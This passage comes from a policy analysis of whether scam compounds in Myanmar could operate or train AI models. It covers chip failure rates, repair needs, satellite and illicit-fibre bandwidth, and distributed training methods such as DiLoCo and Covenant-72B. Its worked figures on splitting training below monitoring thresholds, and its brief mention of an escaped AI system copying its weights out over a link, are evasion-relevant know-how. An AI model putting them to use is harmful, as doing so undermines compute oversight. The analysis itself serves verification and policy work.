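Failures disrupt inference much less because its servers can work separately. SemiAnalysis explains that the software that distributes requests stops using a failed server and sends its unfinished requests to healthy ones. A site with 125 servers would lose less than 1 per cent of its capacity if one failed. The loss is larger if a model spans several servers. In the newest racks, one failed chip can disrupt work on all 72, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025).

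### Checkpoints, spare servers and automatic restarts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training job needs to resume. Lablup's cluster saved one about every 2.2 hours for most of its run, so a failure would destroy about 1.1 hours of work on average. Resuming the job took a median of 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual ones.

A cluster of 1,000 chips failing at the Llama 3 rate would then lose three hours in every 51, or about 6 per cent. Restarting by hand would raise the loss to 9 per cent, which a patient operator could accept. With 10,000 chips, the same delays would lose around half the cluster's time, so a site of that size needs much faster recovery.

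Meta has kept large training jobs running despite breakdowns, but it took a lot of engineering. Its 32,000-chip job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time was left for training. They raised that share to 80 per cent by restarting only the group of chips that contained the fault.

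Automatic restarts also require enough healthy servers. Lablup's training job needed 60 servers and the cluster had three spares. Only four of its 12 series of automatic retries succeeded, partly because the software kept trying when fewer than 60 servers were available. SemiAnalysis reports that experienced cloud companies keep 2 to 6 per cent of their servers spare. At 5 per cent, a 1,000-chip site would need six extra servers, costing about $1.6 million at ordinary prices.

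### What still needs hands

Software alone can fix many faults, but estimates of how many vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures. In another study, on 256 chips, restarting could fix 73 per cent. The remaining faults need at least a hardware reset, and some need a person to replace a part.

| Part | What a worker has to do | Skill needed |
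|---|---|---|
| Power supply or fan | slide out the old unit and slide in a new one | a short demonstration |
| Network cable or optical transceiver | unplug it, clean the contacts, reconnect or replace it | some training and clean tools |
| AI chip | open a 130 kg server, remove the heat sink, replace the chip or the whole eight-chip board | a trained technician |
| Cooling pump | close valves, drain the loop, replace the pump, refill it without trapping air | a refrigeration or plumbing mechanic |

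Some of these repairs can wait. An H100 server keeps working at full speed after losing two of its six power supplies, but a third failure stops it. Network repairs are more urgent for training. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes the constant need to reseat transceivers, clean optical connectors and replace links as one of the most severe obstacles to training in a sealed undersea site.

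Getting a replacement part can take longer than the repair. RDP, an Indian hardware vendor, warns that waiting for a part to clear customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. A smuggler might deliver the part faster, but probably couldn't guarantee the right board on a particular day.

### Who would do the work

Large American data centres commonly employ 50 to a few hundred permanent staff, many of them guards, electricians and cooling mechanics. Staff numbers don't shrink in proportion to the site, because covering a single post day and night takes about five people. A 1,000-chip inference site might manage with 8 to 12: five to watch the hall in shifts, two or three mechanics for generators and cooling, and a few engineers for servers and software. A 10,000-chip site would probably need several dozen. Eight chips need only occasional attention from one competent administrator.

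Those people would also have to replace the outside help that ordinary operators rely on. Five organisations, including Nvidia and the storage supplier, shared the work of running Lablup's 504 chips. Loading the training job once took more than eight hours because 60 servers were overwhelming the storage system with small requests. Tests on two to four servers had shown no problem, and the teams found the cause only by comparing their measurements. The fix cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

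A buyer of smuggled servers can't easily ask Nvidia for help or return a board under warranty. Independent workshops in China repair Nvidia chips, so a compound with Chinese connections might send faulty boards there, though they could be lost on the way. The people who already maintain a compound's computers and phones could replace a power supply, but few would have worked on a high-speed training network.

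### How far an AI could direct repairs

An AI system could probably take over much of the diagnosis. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-weight models. Conflicts between software packages were the most common cause of crashes, at 34.6 per cent, and users' own settings caused many other failures. An AI agent with access to the server's command line can investigate and correct faults like these.

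Hardware faults often leave useful evidence too. Nvidia's chips report numbered error codes, many of which have a standard response, such as restarting a program or rebooting a server. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the company's automated tool identified the faulty server in 97.8 per cent of them. An AI could turn such a result into instructions for an untrained worker, then ask for a photograph of the open server to check that the worker had found the right part.

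Faults that leave no clear evidence would be harder to diagnose. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid calculations to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In ten hardware failures at Lablup, no single measurement gave a consistent warning. Some jobs also take practice, such as seating a heavy heat sink evenly or removing air from a cooling loop, and a beginner's mistake could destroy a board worth more than $200,000. Even with a correct diagnosis, the site would still need the replacement part.

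If a site has only one server, a failure could disable the AI adviser that was supposed to help repair the server. A second server would solve this, or a smaller model on an ordinary desktop could handle simple cases.

### A 1,000-chip site after a year without spare parts

No public study gives the share of H100s that fail permanently each year, so the calculation needs a range. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* provides the low rate, using data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 per cent of the chips in Titan's best-cooled section survived for three years, which implies a loss of at most 1.7 per cent a year. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* provides the high rate, about 9 per cent a year, calculated from the Llama 3 training run. This rate counts every chip and memory fault as a dead chip,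 although a restart or reset would have fixed many of them.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 608 H100s, supports a figure between the two. It found eight cases in 146 days in which a chip could no longer swap faulty memory for spare memory, equivalent to 3.3 per cent of the chips a year. These cases indicate worn memory and aren't a count of chip replacements.

The site starts with 125 servers of eight chips each. If a large model needs all eight chips, one failed chip makes the whole server unusable for that model. The chance that all eight still work after a year is a single chip's yearly survival rate raised to the eighth power, which is 87 per cent at the low failure rate and 47 per cent at the high one.

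| After one year | Low (1.7%) | Middle (3.3%) | High (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 983 | 967 | 910 |
| Servers with all eight chips working | 109 | 96 | 59 |
| Full servers if technicians move good chips between machines | 122 | 120 | 113 |

At the high rate, a technician who can move chips would therefore give the site 54 more fully working servers. If the chips were H200s running the trillion-parameter model used earlier, the site could run about 7,200 agents with that technician and 3,800 without. Servers with a dead chip could still run smaller models that need only four chips.

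These figures exclude failures of mainboards, switches and other parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, where many of the faults required the vendor's help. If those rates refer to servers and none were repaired, 68 to 98 of the 125 would still be working after a year.

Cooling could determine which end of the table's range applies. In the same section of Titan, more than 90 per cent of the chips nearest the cold air supply lasted six years, compared with a little over 60 per cent of those farthest from it. Those rates imply yearly losses of about 2 and 8 per cent, which span almost the whole range. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule on the seabed for two years. Teague and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. However, those servers had no AI chips and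 sat in dry nitrogen surrounded by cold water, while a hall in Myawaddy would have heat, dust and diesel fumes.

Relying on a single server is riskier. At the same rates, a site with eight chips has a 13 to 53 per cent chance of losing at least one within a year. At a larger site, the cooling system is the more serious single point of failure, because one broken chiller could stop all 125 servers within hours.

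## Checking the internet links

A site with power, chips and repair staff still has to move data. An analyst should assess three kinds of traffic separately: traffic between the chips in a cluster, traffic between the site and its users, and the one-time transfer of a model. One satellite dish could carry the text of 10,000 conversations, but not the traffic of a single cable in a training cluster.

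### Text, voice and video

A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits. At 50 tokens a second each, a thousand conversations produce 1.6 megabits a second (Mb/s), about as much as one video call. Some software sends each token separately, with about 200 bytes of addressing and formatting, which would raise the total to about 80 Mb/s. A fraud group can avoid this by sending whole messages.

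Incoming traffic depends on where the operator stores the conversations. In the earlier estimate, an H200 server processed 8,000 tokens of instructions and past messages for each 1,000-token reply, and produced about one reply a second. If the past messages are on the site's own disks, only the victim's latest message has to come in. If a remote office sends the whole history each time, incoming traffic is eight times outgoing traffic.

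| H200 chips | Outgoing text, if every token leaves the site | Incoming text, if users resend the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 Mb/s | 0.3 Mb/s |
| 100 (12 full servers) | 0.4 Mb/s | 3 Mb/s |
| 1,000 | 4 Mb/s | 33 Mb/s |
| 10,000 | 42 Mb/s | 330 Mb/s |

The outgoing figures are probably too high, because much of what a reasoning model writes never leaves the server.

Fraud groups also use voice calls and live video, sometimes with software that replaces the caller's face. A voice call takes roughly 0.1 Mb/s in each direction and a video call about 1.5 Mb/s. Few victims are on a call at any moment. If one server handles 1,760 victims and 1 per cent of them are on video, the calls need about 26 Mb/s each way. A thousand simultaneous calls would need about 100 Mb/s each way for voice or 1,500 Mb/s for video.

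AI agents that browse the web can need even more bandwidth. A typical page with its images is about 2.5 megabytes. If each of the 64 agents on one H200 server loaded a page every 30 seconds, they would use 43 Mb/s, and the 8,000 agents on 1,000 chips would use more than 5,000 Mb/s. Fetching only the text would remove most of that traffic.

### What a satellite terminal delivers

Many remote sites use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ookla, which runs internet speed tests, found median US speeds of 117.74 Mb/s for downloads and 16.91 Mb/s for uploads in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Starlink Median U.S. Speeds Still Short of Federal Minimums*. A Starlink vice president claimed typical speeds of over 200 Mb/s for downloads and over 30 Mb/s for uploads.

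Speeds elsewhere are often lower. JAM Online's *Starlink’s Asia Pacific expansion highlights Performance Gaps, Regulatory Barriers, and Growing Demand* gives Ookla's median download speeds for late 2025 as 98.68 Mb/s in Malaysia and 53.27 Mb/s in the Philippines. In Africa, Developing Telecoms reports, Starlink exceeded 50 Mb/s in 16 of 23 countries in early 2026 and 100 Mb/s in only three. Starlink has no licence in Myanmar, and the figures for nearby countries are only a rough guide to the speeds a compound there would get.

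Upload speed usually limits an AI site more than download speed does, because the site sends out more data than a household. At an upload speed of 17 Mb/s, one terminal could carry about 10,000 text conversations, 170 voice calls or 11 video calls at once. Adding terminals nearby raises these numbers less than proportionally, because terminals close together share the same satellite capacity.

Delay varies more than speed. tech.africa's *Starlink now outpaces local ISPs across Africa, Ookla finds* gives median delays of 39 milliseconds in Kenya (which has a ground station in Nairobi), 127 in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 222 in Liberia. These delays don't matter for text, because a model takes seconds to write a reply. On a voice call, adding 222 milliseconds to the model's response time could cause awkward pauses.

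Data limits depend on the plan and country. In 2025 Starlink's business plans sold fast data in blocks and, once a customer used them up, slowed the connection to about 1 Mb/s for downloads and 0.5 Mb/s for uploads. A thousand text conversations running constantly would use about 520 GB a month. The slowed connection could still carry around 300 of them.

### Bringing in a model

An operator only has to bring in a model's weights once, so a slow connection delays the start of work but doesn't limit it afterwards. The table compares a 500 GB model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights take up 1,560 GB.

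| Connection | 500 GB model | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s, a slowed terminal | 46 days | 144 days |
| 17 Mb/s, median US Starlink upload | 2.7 days | 8.5 days |
| 53 Mb/s, median Philippine Starlink download | 21 hours | 2.7 days |
| 100 Mb/s | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| 556 Mb/s, average traffic on one illegal Thai cable | 2 hours | 6 hours |

The upload row applies to a model leaving the site, for instance if an escaped AI system tried to copy itself elsewhere. A courier may be faster in either direction. Delivering K3.1 Pro on a two-terabyte disk in one day is as fast as sending it over an uninterrupted 144 Mb/s connection.

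### Starlink at the scam compounds

The compounds around Myawaddy turned to Starlink as Thailand cut their other connections. Thailand cut cross-border internet service in February 2025. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites data from the anti-trafficking organisation International Justice Mission showing 2,492 Starlink connections at eight large compounds that April, more than double the number a year earlier. An AFP investigation in The Japan Times found nearly 80 dishes on one roof in KK Park. The investigation also cited data from the regional internet registry that ranked Starlink 56th among Myanmar's internet providers in late April and first every day from 3 July to 1 October.

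In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the company disconnected them. International Justice Mission had counted a similar number, but at only eight of around 30 compounds on the Thai border, and the number of terminals had probably grown since April.

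Kinetz found at least two compounds still using Starlink after the announcement. A worker at one said three of his company's units had stopped working but a fourth still worked. At the median US upload speed, that fourth unit could have carried four times the text traffic of a site with 1,000 H200s.

SpaceX began a wider round of disconnections on 2 July 2026, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access* (2026). These also affected people far from the scam centres. The same outlet's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar* (2026) reports complaints from civil society groups that the restrictions had reached conflict zones in Sagaing, Magway and Rakhine. Between June and October, more than 20 per cent of the Starlink devices in Myanmar lost service, according to the Burmese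 group Athan.

### The return to fibre

Fibre-optic cable carries far more data than a satellite terminal, but someone has to lay it and connect it to a willing or unsuspecting provider. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* (2026) cites local sources who said in August that compounds south of Myawaddy had switched from Starlink to cables from the town, which now ran through active conflict zones to the foot of Mount Mulayit. Operators had been paying 100,000 to 300,000 baht for a Starlink terminal that normally costs about 30,000. The sources suspected that part of the cable route crossed Thailand, but the reporters could not confirm it.

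A resident said that a paid-up Starlink connection could barely support two phones. If that means one or two megabits a second, the connection was too slow for an office full of scammers but could still have carried the text of 600 to 1,200 AI conversations at once. If a compound's operators abandon a link, that is therefore weak evidence that the link is too slow for inference.

Thai police keep finding cables and radio links, which suggests that the trade survives individual raids. The 2024 finds included 16 high-capacity cables into Myanmar (Bangkok Post, *Authorities uncover illegal transmission cables in Tak*) and a line across a bridge into Laos (The Diplomat, *Thai Authorities Cut Illegal Internet Cable Running Into Laos*, 2024). In January 2026, officers cut one cable under the Moei River and found others leading towards Shwe Kokko (The Nation, *Cyber police, NBTC cut cross-border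 internet links in Tak raids*, 2026). Later that month, Thai Examiner reports, they raided buildings in Mae Sot and found an antenna and a dish aimed at Myawaddy, where a building opposite had a matching antenna. Police also traced illegal fibre into Cambodia in July, according to Thairath (2026).

An October 2026 raid in Kanchanaburi province gives the best measure of how much data such a link carries. Tom's Hardware's *Thai cops bust 'audacious' cross-border fiberoptic cable running to Myanmar scam compound* reports that a 48-fibre cable carried 6 terabytes a day to a casino and a suspected scam centre. That averages 556 Mb/s, more than a hundred times the outgoing text of 1,000 H200s. DVB gives the figure as 6 megabytes, which must be a misprint, since DVB contrasts it with 20 to 30 gigabytes for ordinary users.

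The cable could have carried much more. One pair of fibres with ordinary equipment can carry 10,000 Mb/s, so the limit was probably the service someone had bought at the Thai end.

### When the link goes down

Losing a link affects some kinds of AI work immediately and others hardly at all.

| Work | Effect of losing the outside link |
|---|---|
| Text conversations with victims | stop, though a short outage only delays replies |
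| Voice and video calls | end at once |
| Agents using websites or outside accounts | stop at the next request |
| Agents writing software or analysing stored data | continue |
| Training or fine-tuning in one hall | continues |
| Delivering a finished model | has to wait, or go by disk |

Fraud groups are vulnerable to losing their internet links because their victims are always outside the territory. They would also lose the online services from American companies that CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports they use. But a romance scam can survive a day without messages, and text needs so little capacity that one spare terminal or a radio link to the next town could restore contact. An operator with two independent links, such as fibre and satellite, would be much harder to cut off than one with eighty dishes from the same company.

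Losing a connection completely is far worse than having a slow one. Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) describes a village in Myanmar's Kani Township that had lost its Starlink service. Resistance forces learned in advance that the military would bomb the school there, but their warning, which would have taken only a few hundred bytes to send, did not arrive in time and 11 people died.

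Cutting the internet link would not stop an AI system working on local tasks. With its model, data and software already on site, it could write and test programs, work on mathematics or train another model for as long as the power lasted. But it could not earn money online or copy itself to another country over the network, and its human partners would have to pay for fuel and carry its results out.

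### Training behind a slow connection

The very fast network that ordinary training needs runs inside the building. Each server processes its own batch of text, then the servers combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the corrections are 60 GB at 16 bits each. A common way of combining them has each server send and receive about twice that, or 120 GB.

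In a typical H100 cluster, each chip has its own 400 Gb/s network link, about 3,400 times as fast as the median US Starlink download speed and 24,000 times as fast as the upload speed. A server's eight links together can complete the 120 GB exchange in 0.3 seconds. Over a 100 Mb/s connection, the exchange would take 2.7 hours. At one exchange per step, a training run of 50,000 steps would need 15 years for the exchanges alone.

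This result applies to the network inside the hall, because the exchanges between chips never leave it. People often misapply it to the site's outside connection and conclude that a compound with poor internet cannot train a model. A thousand chips at the foot of Mount Mulayit could train as fast as a thousand in Bangkok if they had the same internal network, even if their only outside link were one failing satellite dish.

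An operator would need the outside link mainly to bring in training data, which can be done in advance. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 60 terabytes of text, which would take 56 days to download at 100 Mb/s but fit on three large hard disks. The finished 30-billion-parameter model is only 60 GB, and the operator could send it out by satellite in about eight hours.

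An analyst who wants to know whether a site can train AI models should look at its internal network. Connecting 1,000 H100s at full speed takes about 48 switches with 64 ports each and some 2,000 cables. Inference on separate servers needs almost none of this equipment. If the operator saved money by giving each server a single 100-gigabit link, the servers would take nearly ten seconds to exchange data in each training step. The calculations in a step of four million tokens would take less than two seconds, so the chips would be idle about four-fifths of the time.

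A fast outside connection can also mislead an analyst, because it doesn't show whether a compound's servers can work together. The Kanchanaburi cable's average traffic was about 1/700 of what one H100's network link can carry. Training across clusters in different places over such a cable would require methods that exchange compressed updates only occasionally.

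## Judging whether many small sites could train one model

Low-communication training methods let distant sites train one model together while exchanging data only occasionally. If these methods work well enough, a group that can't power 1,000 chips in one place could divide them among ten compounds.

Large companies are also interested in spreading training across sites, but they would use much better links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10,000 MW training run over 23 large sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The relevant evidence for a compound comes from groups that have trained models over the ordinary internet.

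### Averaging separate copies

Epoch AI calculated that training a 671-billion-parameter model at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mb/s would take about 5,000 years if sites exchanged corrections after every step, as chips in one data hall do.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, which makes the exchanges much rarer. Every site starts a round with the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the data. After a set number of steps, the sites compare notes:

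change at a site = shared weights − the site's weights after its local steps

new shared weights = shared weights − step size × average change

Every site then adopts the new shared weights and starts another round. DiLoCo also carries part of each round's average into the next (momentum), which gave better models than plain averaging. It could run up to 500 local steps per round with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold.

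The copies diverge while they train separately, so the result differs slightly from training on one large cluster. Epoch AI cites later tests in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5.

### Making each update smaller

Even with one exchange per round, each site has to send a lot of data. The changes to a model with 72 billion parameters take up about 290 GB at 32 bits per parameter. A newer method, SparseLoCo, compresses them.

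Sparsification means sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and, in the version used for the largest run so far, sends the 64 biggest changes in each block. Quantisation then rounds each of those to 2 bits. The receiver also has to know which weight each change belongs to, and a position among 4,096 takes 12 bits. Each change therefore takes 14 bits:

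72 billion × 64/4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 2 GB

The 2 GB update is about 146 times smaller than the full set, and most of it consists of positions. A more compact encoding could in theory shrink the update by another third, but the developers found that it took too long to compute.

Throwing away 63 of every 64 changes would normally damage the model. Error feedback prevents most of the damage by keeping a running record of whatever a site didn't send:

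sent = compressed (0.95 × old leftovers + new change)

new leftovers = 0.95 × old leftovers + new change − sent

If a weight needs to move slightly in the same direction every round, its unsent changes add up until their total is among the largest in the block, and the site then sends it.

### Covenant-72B

The largest training run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Covenant AI organised the run through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for AI work. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates the announcement of the finished model to 10 March 2026.

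*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each site needed at least eight B200 chips. In every round the sites trained for 30 local steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. The organisers capped each round at 20 contributing sites, and an average of 16.9 took part. Participants could join or leave freely, and at least 70 contributed at some point. Because anyone could take part, a validator tested whether updates improved the model on small samples of text and chose which ones to include.

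The table compares the result with models trained on ordinary clusters and in two earlier runs over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Where it trained | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 sites per round | 67.1 | 80.6 |
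| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | one cluster | 65.6 | 84.3 |
| K2 Diamond (LLM360) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | one cluster | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Consilience (Psyche) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | internet | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 sites | 32.7 | 70.3 |

Covenant-72B was therefore about as good as Llama 2, scoring slightly higher on MMLU and slightly lower on HellaSwag. The MMLU lead comes largely from a short final phase of training on better data, which raised the score from 62.5. Clark judges in *ImportAI 449* that people would have happily used such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

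Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is close to the smallest case in the earlier training estimates, which 146 H100s in one hall could finish in 100 days. The run is good evidence that scattered sites can do the work of a small cluster, but nobody has yet shown this for a large one.

### One round over satellite and fibre

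Lidin and colleagues report that, with sites limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, the exchange took only 70 seconds per round, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing. These figures are inconsistent if the limits apply to a whole site, because sending a 2 GB update at 110 Mb/s takes 145 seconds and receiving 20 such updates at 500 Mb/s takes almost 11 minutes. Perhaps the sites' real connections were faster, or each chip had its own allowance.

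The next table therefore uses the size of the updates instead of the reported 70 seconds. It assumes that every site has the same link and that, in each round, a site computes for 20 minutes, sends its update and then receives all 20 updates.

| Link at each site (download / upload) | Sending one update | Receiving 20 | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed Starlink, 1 / 0.5 Mb/s | 8.9 hours | 3.7 days | under 1% |
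| Philippine Starlink download with US upload, 53 / 17 Mb/s | 16 minutes | 101 minutes | 15% |
| Median US Starlink, 118 / 17 Mb/s | 16 minutes | 45 minutes | 25% |
| Covenant-72B's stated limits, 500 / 110 Mb/s | 2.4 minutes | 11 minutes | 60% |
| Average traffic on the Kanchanaburi cable, 556 Mb/s each way | 29 seconds | 10 minutes | 66% |
| One pair of fibres, 10,000 Mb/s each way | 2 seconds | 32 seconds | 97% |

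On an ordinary satellite link, the chips would be idle about three-quarters of the time. Each site would also move about 750 GB a day, which would soon use up a data plan sold in blocks. Fibre removes most of the problem, and compounds in the same valley could lay a cable between themselves without a willing internet provider in Thailand.

A site with poor links could also run more local steps per round. At 500 steps, the US Starlink site would spend 85 per cent of its time computing. But Lidin and colleagues warn that synchronising less often makes the model worse, and the effect of such long gaps on a model this large is uncertain. Slower chips would also raise the percentage, but only because the computing would take longer.

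Adding sites slows the exchange, because each site downloads every other site's update. With 100 sites, each would download 200 GB per round, which would take 53 minutes at 500 Mb/s. The group would then need faster links, longer rounds or a central computer that combines the updates before sending them out. Covenant-72B's participants already relied on a different central service, exchanging their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company.

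### Lost and slow sites

A compound may lose its power or internet for days, and in the original DiLoCo the other sites would have to wait for it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a conventional exchange is only as fast as its slowest link and can fail entirely if one link breaks.

Google's answer is a version called Decoupled DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The sites send parts of their models to a central synchroniser, which goes ahead once a minimum number have reported. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for latecomers. It also gives each site a weight based on how much text it has processed:

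weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A slow site contributes less, and a site that goes offline contributes nothing until it reconnects and downloads the latest shared weights. The other sites keep training throughout.

Google tested this in simulations of up to 2.4 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. When 1.2 million chips ran one ordinary job, failures left only 27 per cent of the cluster's time for useful work. The figure rose to 58 per cent for a job that could shrink to the surviving chips, and to 88 per cent for one divided into eight independent groups. These percentages are predictions, because the experiments used only around a thousand real chips. The idea of dividing a job into independent groups applies just as well to eight compounds with one server each.

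The bandwidth may be harder for a compound to match. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the method as a way to train across distant data centres. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, it needs 0.84 gigabits a second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training. The lower figure is still 50 times the median Starlink upload speed in the United States.

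Other groups are trying to do without a synchroniser or reduce the time sites spend waiting. Koneputugodage and colleagues let sites average with random partners, so a missed exchange leaves their copies of the model slightly further apart instead of stopping the round. In *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), sites carry out the exchange while running their next local steps. The tests used models of up to roughly a billion parameters in the first case and half a billion in the second, far smaller than Covenant-72B.

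### Training runs since March 2026

No later training run over the internet of known size has used more computing than Covenant-72B, although one had more parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model spread over 48 A100s in five American data centres. The operators stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. At the run's average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, matching that total would take almost four years.

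No site had to hold the whole Orion-100B model. The developers split it into 16 consecutive stages and put each stage on a single chip. Text passes through the stages, and the chips compress the intermediate results before sending them on. A site can therefore take part with one older chip that rents for $1.25 an hour, whereas Cruz estimates that a Covenant-72B site rents for about $50 an hour.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) went further and used mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The engineering was impressive, but the run used a modest amount of computing, which about 19 H100s in one hall could have done in the same time. The system was also designed for connections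 of 200 Mb/s with a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, which would exclude most of the satellite connections measured in Asia and Africa.

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Well-equipped sites each hold a full copy of the model, while several weaker sites split one copy between them. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, links of 100 to 1,000 Mb/s kept the chips busy over 97 per cent of the time. In tests on a much smaller model, the extra compression raised prediction error by 3 to 4 per cent.

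The network that produced Covenant-72B has since changed direction. BlockEden.xyz reported in April that the network planned a trillion-parameter run after a governance crisis. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the competition that followed, in which participants separately tried to improve the current best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model. A new version replaced the current best only if it predicted text measurably better. After 70 days and 203 replacements, the model scored 75.3 on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B, though its developers don't say whether they checked the training data for test questions.

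A competition like this would suit badly connected compounds, because a 17 GB copy of the model takes just over two hours to upload by satellite. But it doesn't pool the sites' computing as averaging does. More than 90 per cent of the 2,163 challenges failed, and the work behind those added nothing to the model. The network's next model is to have 110 billion parameters. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the published starting version had random weights and no training.

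### How large internet training could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing used in these internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

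Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent many small sites from training one model. INTELLECT-1, trained in 2024, compressed its updates only to 8 bits and exchanged them every 100 steps. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression alone would allow a model eight times larger to be trained over the same links, using about 64 times as much computing, since a larger model also needs more training text. Adding sites lowers the model's quality, but by a tolerable amount. Extending the loss measured at eight sites to 10,000 gives a sixfold penalty, which a patient group could make up with more chips or time.

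Getting the chips is the harder part, and Epoch AI uses other projects to gauge what is possible. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to study proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. A network that size could do a GPT-4-scale run in 100 days. The machines and infrastructure behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of around 1,000 MW. Epoch AI concludes that networks that train models over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade.

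The record since then supports the cautious part of that forecast. Grok 4's training run still used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's, and Grok 4 is no longer new. If training runs over the internet had grown twentyfold a year, one of about 10^25 FLOP would have happened by now, but none is publicly known. Folding@home, Bitcoin and Covenant-72B also grew by inviting anyone to join, which a group hiding from governments couldn't do.

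### The case against relying on large data centres

The same trend is more worrying for anyone enforcing a limit on training. Epoch AI accepts that training over the internet reduces what rules based on large data centres can cover, even if such training never reaches the frontier. Covenant-72B used nearly half the computing allowed under the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. A site with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, just over that proposal's monitoring threshold of 16, so removing one B200 would put the site under it.

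Better training methods strengthen this argument, though judging by Covenant-72B, groups outside the leading companies seem to benefit from them more slowly. The model matched Llama 2 two and a half years later, using a little over half the computing. At Barnett's slowest rate of progress, which cuts the computing needed to a third each year, it should have needed about a fifteenth as much as Llama 2. Spreading the training across many sites explains some of the difference, but most of it probably reflects weaker data and methods.

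The disagreement is about which models are dangerous. Epoch AI's forecast that scattered sites will stay well behind is reassuring if only the best models of the day are dangerous. But if any model above a fixed level of ability is dangerous, scattered sites will eventually be able to train one, and rules that apply only to large data centers won't cover them.

### Dividing a run among compounds

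Epoch AI's way of extending the penalty gives a rough idea of how many chips a divided run would need. Each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the computing by 1.5:

extra computing = 1.5^(log of the number of sites ÷ log of 8)

The table shows how many H100s would match the result of a 100-day run in one hall. It leaves out time lost to slow links, and the larger site counts far exceed any researchers have tested.

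| Run to match | H100s in one hall | H100s per site | Sites | H100s in total | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 16 | 37 | 590 | 29 kW |
| GPT-4 | 5,850 | 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 1.8 MW |
| GPT-4 | 5,850 | 100 | 160 | 16,000 | 180 kW |
| Grok 4 | 146,000 | 1,000 | 490 | 490,000 | 1.8 MW |

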